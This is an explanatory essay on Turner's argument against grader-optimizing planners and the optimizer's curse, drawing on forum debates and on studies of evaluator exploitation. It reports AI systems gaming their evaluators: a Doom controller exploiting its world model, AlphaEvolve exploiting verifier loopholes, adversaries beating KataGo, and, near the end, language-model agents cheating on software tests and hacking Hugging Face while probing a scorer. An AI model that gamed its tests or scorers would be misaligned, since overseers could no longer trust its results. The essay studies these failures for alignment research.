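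Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well (value-child), or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour (evaluation-child). At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her overrate plans that involve time near the teacher. Later he works out her whole way of judging plans. He finds that if he draws certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work.

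Turner also criticizes a planner that scores every possible sequence of actions and carries out the one with the highest score. Its generator lists every plan without searching for ones the evaluator would overrate, but the list still includes any such plans. Turner says that "argmax invokes the optimizer's curse at maximal strength."

The number of plans alone cannot produce this result. A planner with ten possible actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans. If true values and errors were independent and standard normal, as in the earlier example, the best-scoring plan would have an error of about 15 and a true value of about 15. The planner would overestimate the plan, but the plan would still be excellent. For the outcome to be terrible, some plans must have errors far larger than the noise on ordinary plans would suggest, and larger than the most that true value can add to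 a score.

Turner thinks plans that exploit their evaluator probably exist for any simple evaluation procedure, if the planner has enough freedom and looks far enough ahead. He expects the problem to be worse in open-ended settings. It would be hard to create a position in the video game Dota 2 that manipulates a human judge into giving it an absurdly high score, but much easier to create a real-world situation that does so by playing on the judge's insecurities. His personal estimate, which is not based on a calculation, is that there is about a 95 per cent chance that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about a 90 per cent chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

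He makes an exception for a grader that gives a score of 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to all others. Argmax is safe in that case because no other plan can get a high score by exploiting the grader. His claim is about planners that must find good plans the designers could not have written themselves.

### One scale or two kinds of search

In some passages, Turner places the optimizer's curse and adversarial search on a single scale. He calls the actor's exploitation of the grader an instance of the curse, and says there are degrees to it. At the mild end, he might choose between three research directions and underrate one because he was grumpy when he considered it. He might choose badly, but he doesn't expect to die from it. Evaluation-child and argmax are at the severe end.

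In other passages, Turner separates the optimizer's curse from adversarial exploitation. He says a planner that cares about diamonds might choose a bad plan because it accidentally overestimated the plan's value, but it isn't looking for such errors. Someone objected that the optimizer's curse is unavoidable, since the best policy is still to choose the plan with the best prediction. Turner replied that a small error is not the same as a maximal one.

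The single scale describes how strongly the whole process selects for high scores, while the separation describes what the generator aims at. With argmax over all plans, the ranking step does all the selecting. A skilled grader-optimizer can reach the same top-scoring plan after a handful of comparisons, because its generator has already done most of the selecting. In the limit both planners pick the same plan, so a single scale is enough to describe them, but with a realistic amount of search they differ greatly. Comparing fewer plans would protect a designer from the blind planner's rare mistakes, but might make no difference to a planner whose first proposal already exploits an evaluator error.

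Turner clarified in December 2022 that if he thinks of five things to do with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun, he is using a grader but is not a grader-optimizer. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. He therefore doesn't object to every ranking step.

David Manheim, who co-wrote the Goodhart taxonomy, commented that grader-optimization is adversarial Goodhart, especially the form he and Garrabrant named after Campbell's law. In that model, the agent has a separate goal, such as a contractor's profit. Evaluation-child has no goal besides the grade, so he is more like the people in their cobra model. From either label, a designer can learn who is optimizing the metric, but not which part of the planner is doing it.

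### A planner that is supposed to avoid the problem

Some readers doubted that value-child could exist as a working mind. Turner answered with a detailed story of the boy's first day at school, in which he walks away from friends who are discussing a video game because he expects the talk to distract him in class. In an appendix to his next essay, Turner also sketched pseudocode for a planner that values diamonds:

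1. Start with an empty plan, predict its consequences and score them by the number of diamonds.
2. Sample five modifications to the plan from a generative model, which has learned what sort of changes to suggest.
3. Go through the modifications, predict the consequences of each modified plan, and score them.
4. Keep a modification that scores higher than the current plan, then sample more.
5. When no sampled modification helps, carry out the plan.

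The resulting plan may itself be to search in some other way, for example by researching better methods of diamond synthesis. Turner warns that the code leaves a lot out. It also mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the modified one, but the comments make the intention clear.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked why this loop is not itself a grader-optimizer, since he thought the only point of sampling the modifications was to find plans that the diamond evaluator scores highly. If the loop is one, then Turner has proposed a grader-optimizer that might work. Otherwise, Shah wanted to know what change would turn it into one.

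The loop is a score follower because it builds on changes that raised the score. It can accumulate error even if nothing in it is designed to find error. Suppose each modification changes the plan's true value by a standard normal amount and its error by an independent standard normal amount, and that the error recurs whenever the evaluator scores the plan. Half of all modifications then raise the score. If the loop keeps the first modification that raises the score in each batch of five, and stops when none of the five does, it keeps 31 modifications on average and scores about 62. The final plan's true value and error both average 17.5. A blind search over 62 plans in the standard normal example would produce an average error of only about 1.6.

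A planner can greatly overrate its own plan even if nothing in the planner represents the evaluator or aims at errors. But the plan is also very good, because the planning loop increases the plan's true value as fast as it increases the evaluator's error. Whether that continues depends on which plans the generative model produces.

### Looking for a definition

Shah suggested two possible definitions. To test them, he and Turner compared the diamond evaluator with a second evaluator, which scores a plan by predicting the diamond evaluator's output. One example is a plan to find a software fault that makes the diamond evaluator output infinity. The diamond evaluator rejects this plan because it predicts few diamonds, but the second evaluator approves it because it predicts an infinite score.

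Shah first suggested that a grader-optimizer is a planner whose grader would rate a search for ways to trick it favorably. Turner disagreed, arguing that the second evaluator tricks the diamond evaluator rather than itself, and that the diamond evaluator has no influence on the decision.

The other suggestion, that a grader-optimizer is a planner that models its grader, would put value-child and evaluation-child in the same category. Turner expects good planners to think about their own evaluators too, to keep those evaluators from being fooled.

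Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, so he relied on examples. He tried several definitions, such as a planner that makes decisions mainly to get high outputs from an evaluative part, but thought none was sufficient.

Turner also offered an analogy with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce a measure of its error called the loss. He said that this is very different from picking at random among all the networks with the lowest possible loss. As evidence, he cited a comparison between a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained directly and one of the same size that learned from a 7.1-billion-parameter model. If gradient descent reliably found the lowest possible loss, he argued, learning from a larger model could not reduce it further. Similarly, a planner that makes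 local improvements need not end up at the plan its evaluator rates highest.

Shah thought that treating gradient descent as a search for the lowest loss was still a decent first approximation. The analogy shows that the loop differs from argmax over all plans, but not that it differs from a grader-optimizer, because evaluation-child could also improve his plans step by step and never find the best trick.

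Shah later described two ways to make the loop more dangerous. The first replaces the sampled modifications with a direct search for whatever raises the score most, for example by following the evaluator's gradient. This makes adversarial inputs more likely because it changes which plans the planner considers. The second uses the evaluator that predicts its own future output, which he called a bad grader. He attributed the danger to the generator in the first case and the evaluator in the second, and saw no need for a separate category of grader-optimizers.

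### What the generator has learned to propose

Turner first answered that swapping the evaluator would turn his loop into a grader-optimizer. Shah pointed out that the rest of the planner would stay the same, so it would search no harder for errors than before. Turner then corrected himself and said the generator would have to be different too.

His reason was that generators learn from past rewards. A campaigner for animal welfare and a businessman think of different plans as well as scoring them differently. An AI system rewarded for raising the diamond evaluator's output would have learned tricks that work on that evaluator, and might spontaneously propose to study the evaluator's code. A system rewarded for making diamonds would propose plans about diamonds. It could still stumble on a plan that fooled its evaluator, but its training would not have taught it to look for one. Turner concluded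 that a designer can't freely swap one model for another as the generator or the grader.

The simple model of the loop supports him on this point. The table compares three generators. The first proposes random changes, the second has learned to propose changes that add an average of 1 to the plan's true value, and the third has learned to propose changes that add an average of 1 to the evaluator's error. Everything else is the same.

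| Generator | Average gain in score per kept modification | Gain in true value | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random modifications | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Trained towards value | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| Trained towards error | 1.58 | 0.29 | 1.29 |

The two trained generators have identical scores, and the loop accepts 76 per cent of the modifications from each. The ranking step adds 0.29 to the error in both cases by favouring lucky modifications. The difference in error between the two, 1 per modification, comes entirely from what the generators propose. So two planners with the same code and the same pattern of scores can differ in the way Turner describes.

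Shah replied that the argument must then be about training, and that Turner had compared two finished designs but said little about how developers would produce the good one. If the errors a generator searches for depend on its training history, developers have to reward the right things, which also requires accurate evaluation. If a system puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the trainers reward it because they don't notice, they are training it to make pictures of diamonds. Shah also imagined "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

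Turner proposed that they mostly disagreed about relative difficulty. He thought a grader-optimizer would be harder to build than a planner with values of its own, and much harder to get good results from. Shah did not think this settled the matter, because without a definition of "grader-optimizer" he could not tell whether he disputed the claim that grader-optimizers are bad or the claim that the designs he cared about were grader-optimizers. Those designs included debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and approval-directed agents, which choose the actions an overseer would rate most highly.

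Charles Foster, another participant, defended Turner's preference by arguing that it requires less of developers. To get diamonds from a grader-optimizer, they must train the actor to pursue the grades and build a grader that the actor cannot exploit. With a planner that values diamonds, they only need to instil that value. Shah replied that both of Foster's problems come from the underlying difficulty of accurately evaluating what an AI system proposes. Developers who could not evaluate proposals accurately would probably instil the wrong values, and those who could would already have a robust grader.

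Shah acknowledged a gap in this reply, which is that a partial solution might be enough for training but not for a grader that has to withstand a search. Suppose an evaluator greatly overrates one plan in a million. If training covers 10,000 typical plans, the flaw will probably never come up, so the developers never reward it. A planner that keeps pursuing that evaluator's grades after training could still search for the flaw and find it. Turner's design has an advantage here, but only if the flaw is rare in training and the planner has learned to value diamonds.

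By the end, Foster agreed that neither design was obviously more promising, although he still favoured the one with direct values. Shah leaned towards grader-optimizers for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, because a grader can give high scores to plans that first help them work it out.

### Judging the search method

Foster also made a suggestion that does not depend on how the planner learned its goals. He imagined the program trace of a planner that lists all possible plans and runs argmax on them. The planner predicts what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it generated its plans by method Y. If it also predicted the results of its method, it would foresee that searching all plans would turn up one that fools its grader, and it would choose another method.

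Turner's essays rely on the same idea. A planner that values diamonds can predict that some lines of thought, such as simulating a persuasive superintelligence, would lead it to overrate a bad plan. Following them would produce few diamonds, so it avoids them as it would any other waste of diamonds, and thinks about better synthesis methods instead.

In Wahi's five-output example, the chosen output gets worse once the planner compares more than about eight candidates. A planner that could predict the true value of each search's winner would stop at about eight, while one that judged searches by the scores they would produce would always choose the widest. To make that prediction, the planner would need to know roughly how often the evaluator makes a serious mistake and how large such mistakes are, but not which output the evaluator overrates.

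That knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the scores. Vivek Hebbar, in a comment that Turner discusses, described a planner that tries to serve an ideal measure of value, which its evaluator only approximates. When the planner considers the plan "search widely for whatever my evaluator rates highest," the evaluator can infer that it probably has adversarial inputs and that the plan would therefore do badly by the ideal measure, so it gives the plan a low score. Turner doubts that people have such an ideal measure in their heads, but he agrees that a planner can reason about its own unreliability.

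The weak point is that the planner uses a fallible evaluator to judge how fallible that evaluator is. If it underestimates how severe its errors are, it will search too widely, just as a designer who underestimates the noise will shrink the scores too little. Turner considers the objection that a planner that grows smarter might in effect consider more options and so bring the curse back. He answers that a planner that foresees this will not choose to become smarter in that way, but this answer covers only the dangers the planner can foresee.

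Planners without values of their own could also reflect like this. Shah pointed out that a good grader would give low grades to plans to search for its errors. He also said that a person and a grader-optimizer, taken together, would still try to avoid grading errors, as long as the grader gives high grades to plans that make it harder to fool. Foster replied that high grades for those plans aren't enough. If even one plan that fools the grader gets a higher grade than every plan to improve it, an actor that cares only about grades will skip the improvements. Shah agreed, but did not think this favoured either design.

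In Turner's pseudocode, reflection depends on the generator too. The evaluator can reject a dangerous search method that the generator proposes, but the planner can switch to a better method only if the generator proposes that as well. The planner never evaluates the loop's own method, which is fixed at sampling five modifications at a time.

### Whose standard the errors are measured by

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, thought Turner had misidentified the problem. He commented that people choose plans more or less by optimizing the output of an internal grader, and doubted that anyone could build an artificial general intelligence that did not. Turner replied that searching all possible plans for the one a person's values rate most highly would probably turn up something absurd, such as twitching on the floor. He took this to show that the brain does something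 else, but it could equally show that the brain ranks plans and only considers a few sensible ones.

Byrnes suggested that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change, ignore warning signs such as a plan seeming sketchy, and are applied to an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the clarification about five plans with his brother.

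Byrnes also raised a problem that the clarification does not remove. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI system that values diamonds directly. The system's concept of a diamond may differ slightly from the programmer's. If it finds something that fits its concept but not his, he will see an exploit, while the system will treat it as a clever way to make diamonds. Removing the separate grader moves the conflict from between two parts of the planner to between the planner and the programmer, where it is easier to overlook.

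Turner measures accidental errors against the planner's own goal, while Byrnes and Shah measure them against the designer's. By the designer's standard, any difference between the two goals counts as error, even if the planner makes no mistakes by its own. Shah gave the example of a diamond-making system that considers a cheaper process that leaves more impurities. Even a 0.001 per cent saving would be huge across many factories. The system therefore examines how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, which from outside looks much like a search for loopholes.

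Turner answers that having different values from someone doesn't mean searching for the differences. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that Turner would dislike. Turner is right, but the harm doesn't require such a search. The score follower on the capped sphere didn't aim at error, yet it put nearly all its effort into error once real value had reached its limit. A planner with a slightly wrong idea of diamonds could do the same once impure stones became the easier way to raise its count.

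### People who fool themselves

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, questioned Turner's claim that planners with ordinary values rarely run into adversarial inputs. He pointed out that people often fall for scams, join cults and invent strange ideologies, even though they have values and consider few plans. Turner answered that in most of these cases, other people had designed the ideas to win support. Dai thought that many bad religions and philosophies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

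Turner had said that he usually considers at most three plans when he plans something. A person who considered three plans a day for 50 years would consider about 55,000. If one plan in a million would badly fool them, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of ever meeting one. A million such people would together meet about 55,000 such plans. Dai argued that a highly capable AI system might have to search as much as a whole society does, and through less familiar ideas. It could then come across dangerous thoughts as often as a society does, even if its plan generator did not steer towards them.

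Another commenter described how value-child might read about neurosurgery, come to believe that an operation would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to perform it. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an upward error in value-child's evaluation. He claimed only that value-child does not look for such errors on purpose.

Turner also described a case in which one part of a mind does look for another part's errors. Someone who wants a gold-plated laptop might tell themselves that buying it will help people by stimulating the economy. Their desire for luxury has shaped the plan to appeal to their altruism. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning, and expects it to disappear in agents that are smart enough to bargain between their competing values. Until an agent can do that, a planner with several values can contain a generator steered towards an evaluator's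 errors, even if nobody designed it as a grader-optimizer.

Dai also asked whether Turner's alternative was still argmax over the plans that the planner had not ruled out. Turner thought this description left out the important part, because planning consists mostly of deciding what to think about. Dai is right that the ranking step still selects for errors in a plan's favor, and a larger set of remaining plans tends to contain more of them. But a good generator changes which plans are in the set as well as how many there are.

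### Sampling likely plans instead of maximizing

One commenter compared human planning to an image generator that combines a model of plausible pictures with a signal from a classifier. On this view, the brain starts from plausible plans and shifts them towards those that seem likely to work. If it dropped the model of plausible plans and searched only for the plan that the classifier scored highest, it would get nonsense.

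Others disputed whether this is really different from argmax. Suppose the generator proposes each plan x with probability P(x), and the planner may choose any new set of probabilities π(x). It wants a high average score but pays a cost for moving away from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It therefore maximizes

average of S under π − KL(π, P).

Written out, this is the sum over all plans of

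π(x) × [S(x) − ln π(x) + ln P(x)].

Apart from a constant, this equals minus the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to P(x)e^S(x). A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is

π(x) proportional to P(x) × e^S(x).

Sampling from this adjusted distribution therefore solves a maximization problem. Conditioning in the strict sense differs slightly, because it multiplies each plan's probability by 1 if the plan meets a condition and by 0 otherwise.

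Foster accepted this but said it did not answer his question. The mathematics maximizes over probability distributions, whereas argmax maximizes over individual plans. Another commenter's example shows how much the results can differ. If someone wants a language model to write a 600-token essay praising a company, ordinary sampling should mostly give reasonable essays, but a search for the best-scoring text might return the word "good" 600 times.

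Suppose that a natural essay is 600 tokens long and involves eight equally likely choices at every token. Any particular essay then has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴². Suppose also that the model starts repeating "good" once in a billion essays, and then continues with a probability of 0.9 at each token. The repetitive essay has a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁶. Sampling from the model would practically never produce it, but a search for the most probable text under the same model would choose it, because it is far more probable than any single natural essay.

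However, sampling protects the planner only while the samples stay close to the generator's usual output. If the planner multiplies the scores by a large number before adjusting the probabilities, it will mostly sample the highest-scoring plans. Wahi used this adjustment to imitate training, and it made the overrated output far more common. A commenter in the exchange about sampling made a similar point, that conditioning has its largest effects when the condition is very unlikely.

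In the standard normal example, about one plan in 430 scores above 4. A planner that picks one of these at random gets an average score of 4.42, of which 2.21 is error. If it instead picks the best of 430 plans, the average error is 2.1. So choosing at random among high-scoring plans leads to almost the same overrating as choosing the top-scoring plan. The overrating would disappear only if the planner could select plans for being truly good, but it observes only their scores.

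In a similar exchange, one commenter argued that argmax selects for noise when estimates are uncertain, and that practical planners would instead use something like softmax, which chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Dai replied that softmax will still choose an option almost every time if its estimated value is vastly higher than the others'. Softmax picks an option about 22,000 times as often as a rival that scores 10 points lower, whether the gap comes from true value or from error.

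## What working planners do with their evaluators' errors

Turner and his critics argued mostly about hypothetical planners, but researchers have also built planners and compared the chosen plan's score with what happened when the planner carried it out.

### Training a game player inside a model of the game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to play a scene from the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game itself. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. A game lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute. A program solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

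"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained two neural networks on recordings of 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One compresses each frame into 64 numbers. The other uses those numbers and the player's action to predict the numbers for the next frame and whether the player dies. Together they form a world model, a learned imitation of the game. A third network, the controller, chooses the player's actions and has only 1,088 adjustable weights.

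A candidate plan is one setting of those weights. The evaluator is the world model. A plan's score is how long the controller survives in the imitation game, and its true value is how long the same controller survives in the real game. The generator is an evolutionary algorithm that tries many settings and moves towards those that score well, so it is a score follower.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from shooting in some of the games simulated by the world model. Sometimes it moved so that a fireball vanished as it formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber call this an adversarial policy. They note that the controller had unusually good access to its evaluator because its inputs included the prediction network's internal state, and they compare this to seeing inside the game engine's memory.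 *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent playing the model instead of the game. No part of the system was designed to fool the world model, but the algorithm optimized only for long survival, and preventing fireballs was an easy way to achieve it.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the imitation game is. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in 100 real games:

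| Temperature | Survival in the world model | Survival in the real game | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A player that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game. A designer who picked the temperature by the scores inside the model would have chosen 0.10 and got a controller no better than random.

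The huge error at 0.10 probably comes from the evaluator overrating almost every controller, rather than from the search exploiting its errors. At that temperature, the prediction network gets stuck on outcomes in which no fireball forms, and the monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does. Almost any controller would get close to the maximum score, so the search has no way to tell good controllers from bad ones. The result at 0.50 is so similar that it may have the same cause. The published table doesn't include a score for the random player inside the world model, which would have shown how much of the error was there before any search.

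At temperatures of 1.15 and 1.30, the world model underestimated the controllers' scores because its simulated game had become harder than the real one. Selection may still have favoured controllers that the model overrated relative to others, but the overall underestimate outweighed this effect. A designer therefore can't tell from the sign of the error whether the search exploited the model.

Noise causes the optimizer's curse, but adding randomness to the evaluator helped here because the randomness is in the imitation game, and the controller has to survive whatever the game produces. A trick that depends on predicting exactly how the model will respond becomes less reliable as the temperature rises.

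### Two searches through the same world model

Changing the temperature changes the evaluator, so to isolate the generator's contribution, the designer has to keep the evaluator fixed and change the search. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) does this.

Their planners control simulated robots and similar objects. A planner gets a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal, and looks for a short sequence of actions that will turn one into the other. An image encoder converts each picture into a list of numbers. The world model predicts the list that a sequence of actions will lead to, and the planner tries to minimize the squared distance between that list and the goal's. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the chosen actions in the simulator, encoded the real outcome and measured its distance from the goal.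 They define the

model-simulator gap = real distance − predicted distance.

If the score S is minus the predicted distance and the true value V is minus the real distance, this gap is the error E = S − V.

They compared two ways of searching:

- Gradient-based planning starts from one random sequence of actions. It calculates how small changes to the actions would affect the predicted distance, adjusts them all accordingly, and repeats this 100 times.
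- The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws 300 sequences from a normal distribution, finds the 30 with the best scores, and fits a new distribution to them. It repeats this 30 times and carries out the average of the last 30 winners.

On 50 new tasks in which a ball must get through a maze, the gap grew steadily during gradient-based planning. The predicted distance fell as it should, but the real distance did not. CEM had practically no gap.

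The simple optimizer's curse predicts the opposite result. CEM scores 9,000 sequences each time it plans, while gradient-based planning scores about 100 versions of a single sequence, so CEM has far more chances to choose a sequence with an error in its favor. Following the scores doesn't explain the result on its own either, because CEM also bases later sequences on those that scored well.

Gradient-based search and CEM differ in how precisely they can follow the score. The gradient gives the direction in which the prediction improves fastest, even if the improvement depends on an exact combination of small changes that makes no difference in the simulator. CEM can move towards a flaw only if enough of its samples happen to benefit from it. It also carries out an average of good sequences instead of the single best one, and the average may miss a narrow flaw that one of those sequences hit.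 These reasons are likely, but the experiment did not test them separately. The comparison is also not a full generator-swap test, because it follows each search as it progresses and does not match plans with equal scores.

The gap affected how often the planners reached the goal. The table gives their success rates, each from 50 trials. The last two columns are for gradient-based planning after two kinds of retraining.

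| Task | CEM | Gradient-based | After retraining on its own plans | After adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 92% | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Ball in a maze | 92% | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Finding a door in a wall | 82% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 66% | 42% | not tested | 76% |

With so few trials, the two-point difference on the wall task could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 24-point differences on the maze and arm tasks. A planner can also fail because it never finds a plan that scores well, so a low success rate alone does not prove exploitation. Comparing the plans' scores with their actual results helps separate these explanations. In the maze, gradient-based planning found plans that had excellent scores but did not work.

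Agrawal and colleagues used the two kinds of retraining to find out why. They first hypothesized that gradient-based planning leads the world model into situations missing from its training data. To test this, they ran the planner, recorded where its actions actually led, and trained the model on those recordings. Success rose in the maze but not on the other two tasks, and the gap did not shrink.

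Their second hypothesis was that the score responds too erratically to small changes in the actions. To test this, they trained the model on recorded actions and states with small changes, chosen to increase its prediction error the most. The score then varied more smoothly with the actions, the gap shrank, and gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM on all four tasks. This supports the second hypothesis, although the altered examples also exposed the model to some unfamiliar situations. The first retraining may have failed because it corrected only the mistakes the planner had already found, and the planner could still find others.

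This makes the errors more like those of image classifiers than like the extremal error of a plan far outside the evaluator's experience.

The gap can also miss errors, because both distances use the same image encoder. If the encoder confuses a failed outcome with the goal, both distances are small and the gap doesn't reveal the failure. The success rates don't depend on the encoder, so it is useful to measure them as well as the gap.

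CEM resists errors, but it isn't always the better search. Agrawal and colleagues also planned human body movements, using recordings of real people, with 48 numbers for each action. Over the longest sequences, CEM did worse than gradient-based planning, even when both used the original world model. As on the sphere, a weaker search of a large space finds plans with less error but also less value.

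### What self-play left uncorrected in Go

The planners in these two cases found their own evaluators' errors. In the board game Go, however, a very strong planner had serious errors for years, and only a separately trained opponent exposed them.

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network has a policy head, the generator, which suggests moves, and a value head, the evaluator, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search explores how the game might continue after each promising move, evaluates the positions it reaches, and uses the results to choose a move. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The value head learned to predict who would win these games, and the policy head learned to imitate the search's choices.

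In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to win, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the policy head to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. It therefore had a model of the opposing planner's generator as well as a record of past results.

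The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

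The researchers trained another adversary against the version with the rule, this time using 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's training. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. So the value head was wrong about a whole class of positions that a person could recognise, not just about one unusual sequence of moves.

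Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three changes would remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already made, was to start a small share of its self-play games from positions that featured the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained fresh adversaries against each of the three programs. The table includes the earlier results and gives the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move.

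| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that used 512 visits.

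Extensive self-play may have left this error in place because both players have the same blind spot. Suppose KataGo has a vulnerable ring, and an opponent with the same blind spot finds the capture in only one game in 200. If KataGo wins all the others, its value head learns to predict a 99.5 per cent chance of winning. That estimate is accurate in self-play but far too high against an opponent that always finds the capture. Consistent with this explanation, Wang and colleagues found that in the games KataGo lost to the adversary, its predictions were much less accurate than in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves from the end.

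Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause but have not proved it. They used a vision transformer to rule out the main alternative explanation, that the earlier type of network, used by KataGo and probably by the other vulnerable programs, could not recognise large rings.

These results bear on Turner's argument in two ways. KataGo ranks candidate moves with its own flawed evaluator, sometimes after examining millions of positions, and still plays far better than any human in ordinary games. A planner can therefore search extensively with a seriously flawed evaluator and still produce good plans. However, KataGo's search may often have selected positions that the value head overrated. In self-play, and against people who didn't know the attack, no opponent exploited the mistake, so the game results would not have revealed it.

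Searching more also made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary's win rates at a million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but both are clearly below 97 per cent. In the best-of-n experiments, by contrast, the chosen answer eventually got worse, because a wider search adds candidates without making the evaluator's scores any more accurate. Extra tree search also adds options, but it corrects some of the evaluator's errors by looking further ahead. Some of the positions it reaches come after the capture, where even a flawed value head can detect that the ring has gone.

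In ordinary use, a planner may never run into its evaluator's worst errors. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Its good record against ordinary opponents was therefore weak evidence about which errors a directed search would find.

### Mathematical programs and leaky checks

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies a system called AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In most of these, the goal is to find an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as a graph with many edges and no triangles. The generator is a language model that rewrites the better-scoring programs from earlier rounds. The evaluator, normally supplied by the user, is code that runs each program and scores the result.

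In its usual mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for good objects. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One request to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. If a run produces 1,000 programs and each tests a million objects, the final object is the highest-scoring of a billion.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. They mention two sources: a verifier that checks a condition at separate points, although the condition should hold everywhere, and unreliable answers from cheap language models that formed part of the set-up.

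A simple function shows how the first kind of loophole works. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at every multiple of 0.01. The function

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

is zero at all those points, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere in between. A score follower could reach a function like this gradually if small dips between the checked points already improved the score. A language model might also notice the gap and write such a function directly. The reported behaviour fits either route, and neither requires anyone to have asked the system to cheat.

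The two loopholes need different tests. In the example, checking more points would expose the error, but re-scoring the winner with the same verifier would not. Re-scoring helps if the loophole comes from a language model that gives different answers to the same question, because some programs will have won through a lucky answer.

Partial credit in the evaluator's score can lead a search to good solutions as well as to exploits. For example, Georgiev and colleagues worked on the problem of how many cylinders can all touch one another. They had more success when the evaluator used the distances between cylinders instead of counting the ones that touched, because the score then improved as cylinders moved closer together.

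The system Georgiev and colleagues used matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several, so a strong search does not always end in exploitation. If the evaluator checks exactly what the mathematicians want, there is no error to exploit, but difficulties arise when the score covers only part of the goal. For one family of problems, they wanted constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers, but the evaluator could try only a finite list. They had a second AI system derive a formula for the size of each promising construction, then compared the formula with the sizes they had computed. In one case, a third system turned the proof into a form a computer could check. In harder cases, they checked the proofs by hand.

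*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also uses AlphaEvolve and leaves the same work to people. They have to design evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics and supply the arguments that lead from test results to a theorem.

### Language-model agents and outside scorers

Some language-model agents now exploit their tests often enough to make the results hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The estimates ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considered none of them reliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,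 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents jointly hacked the company Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators concluded the agents were trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

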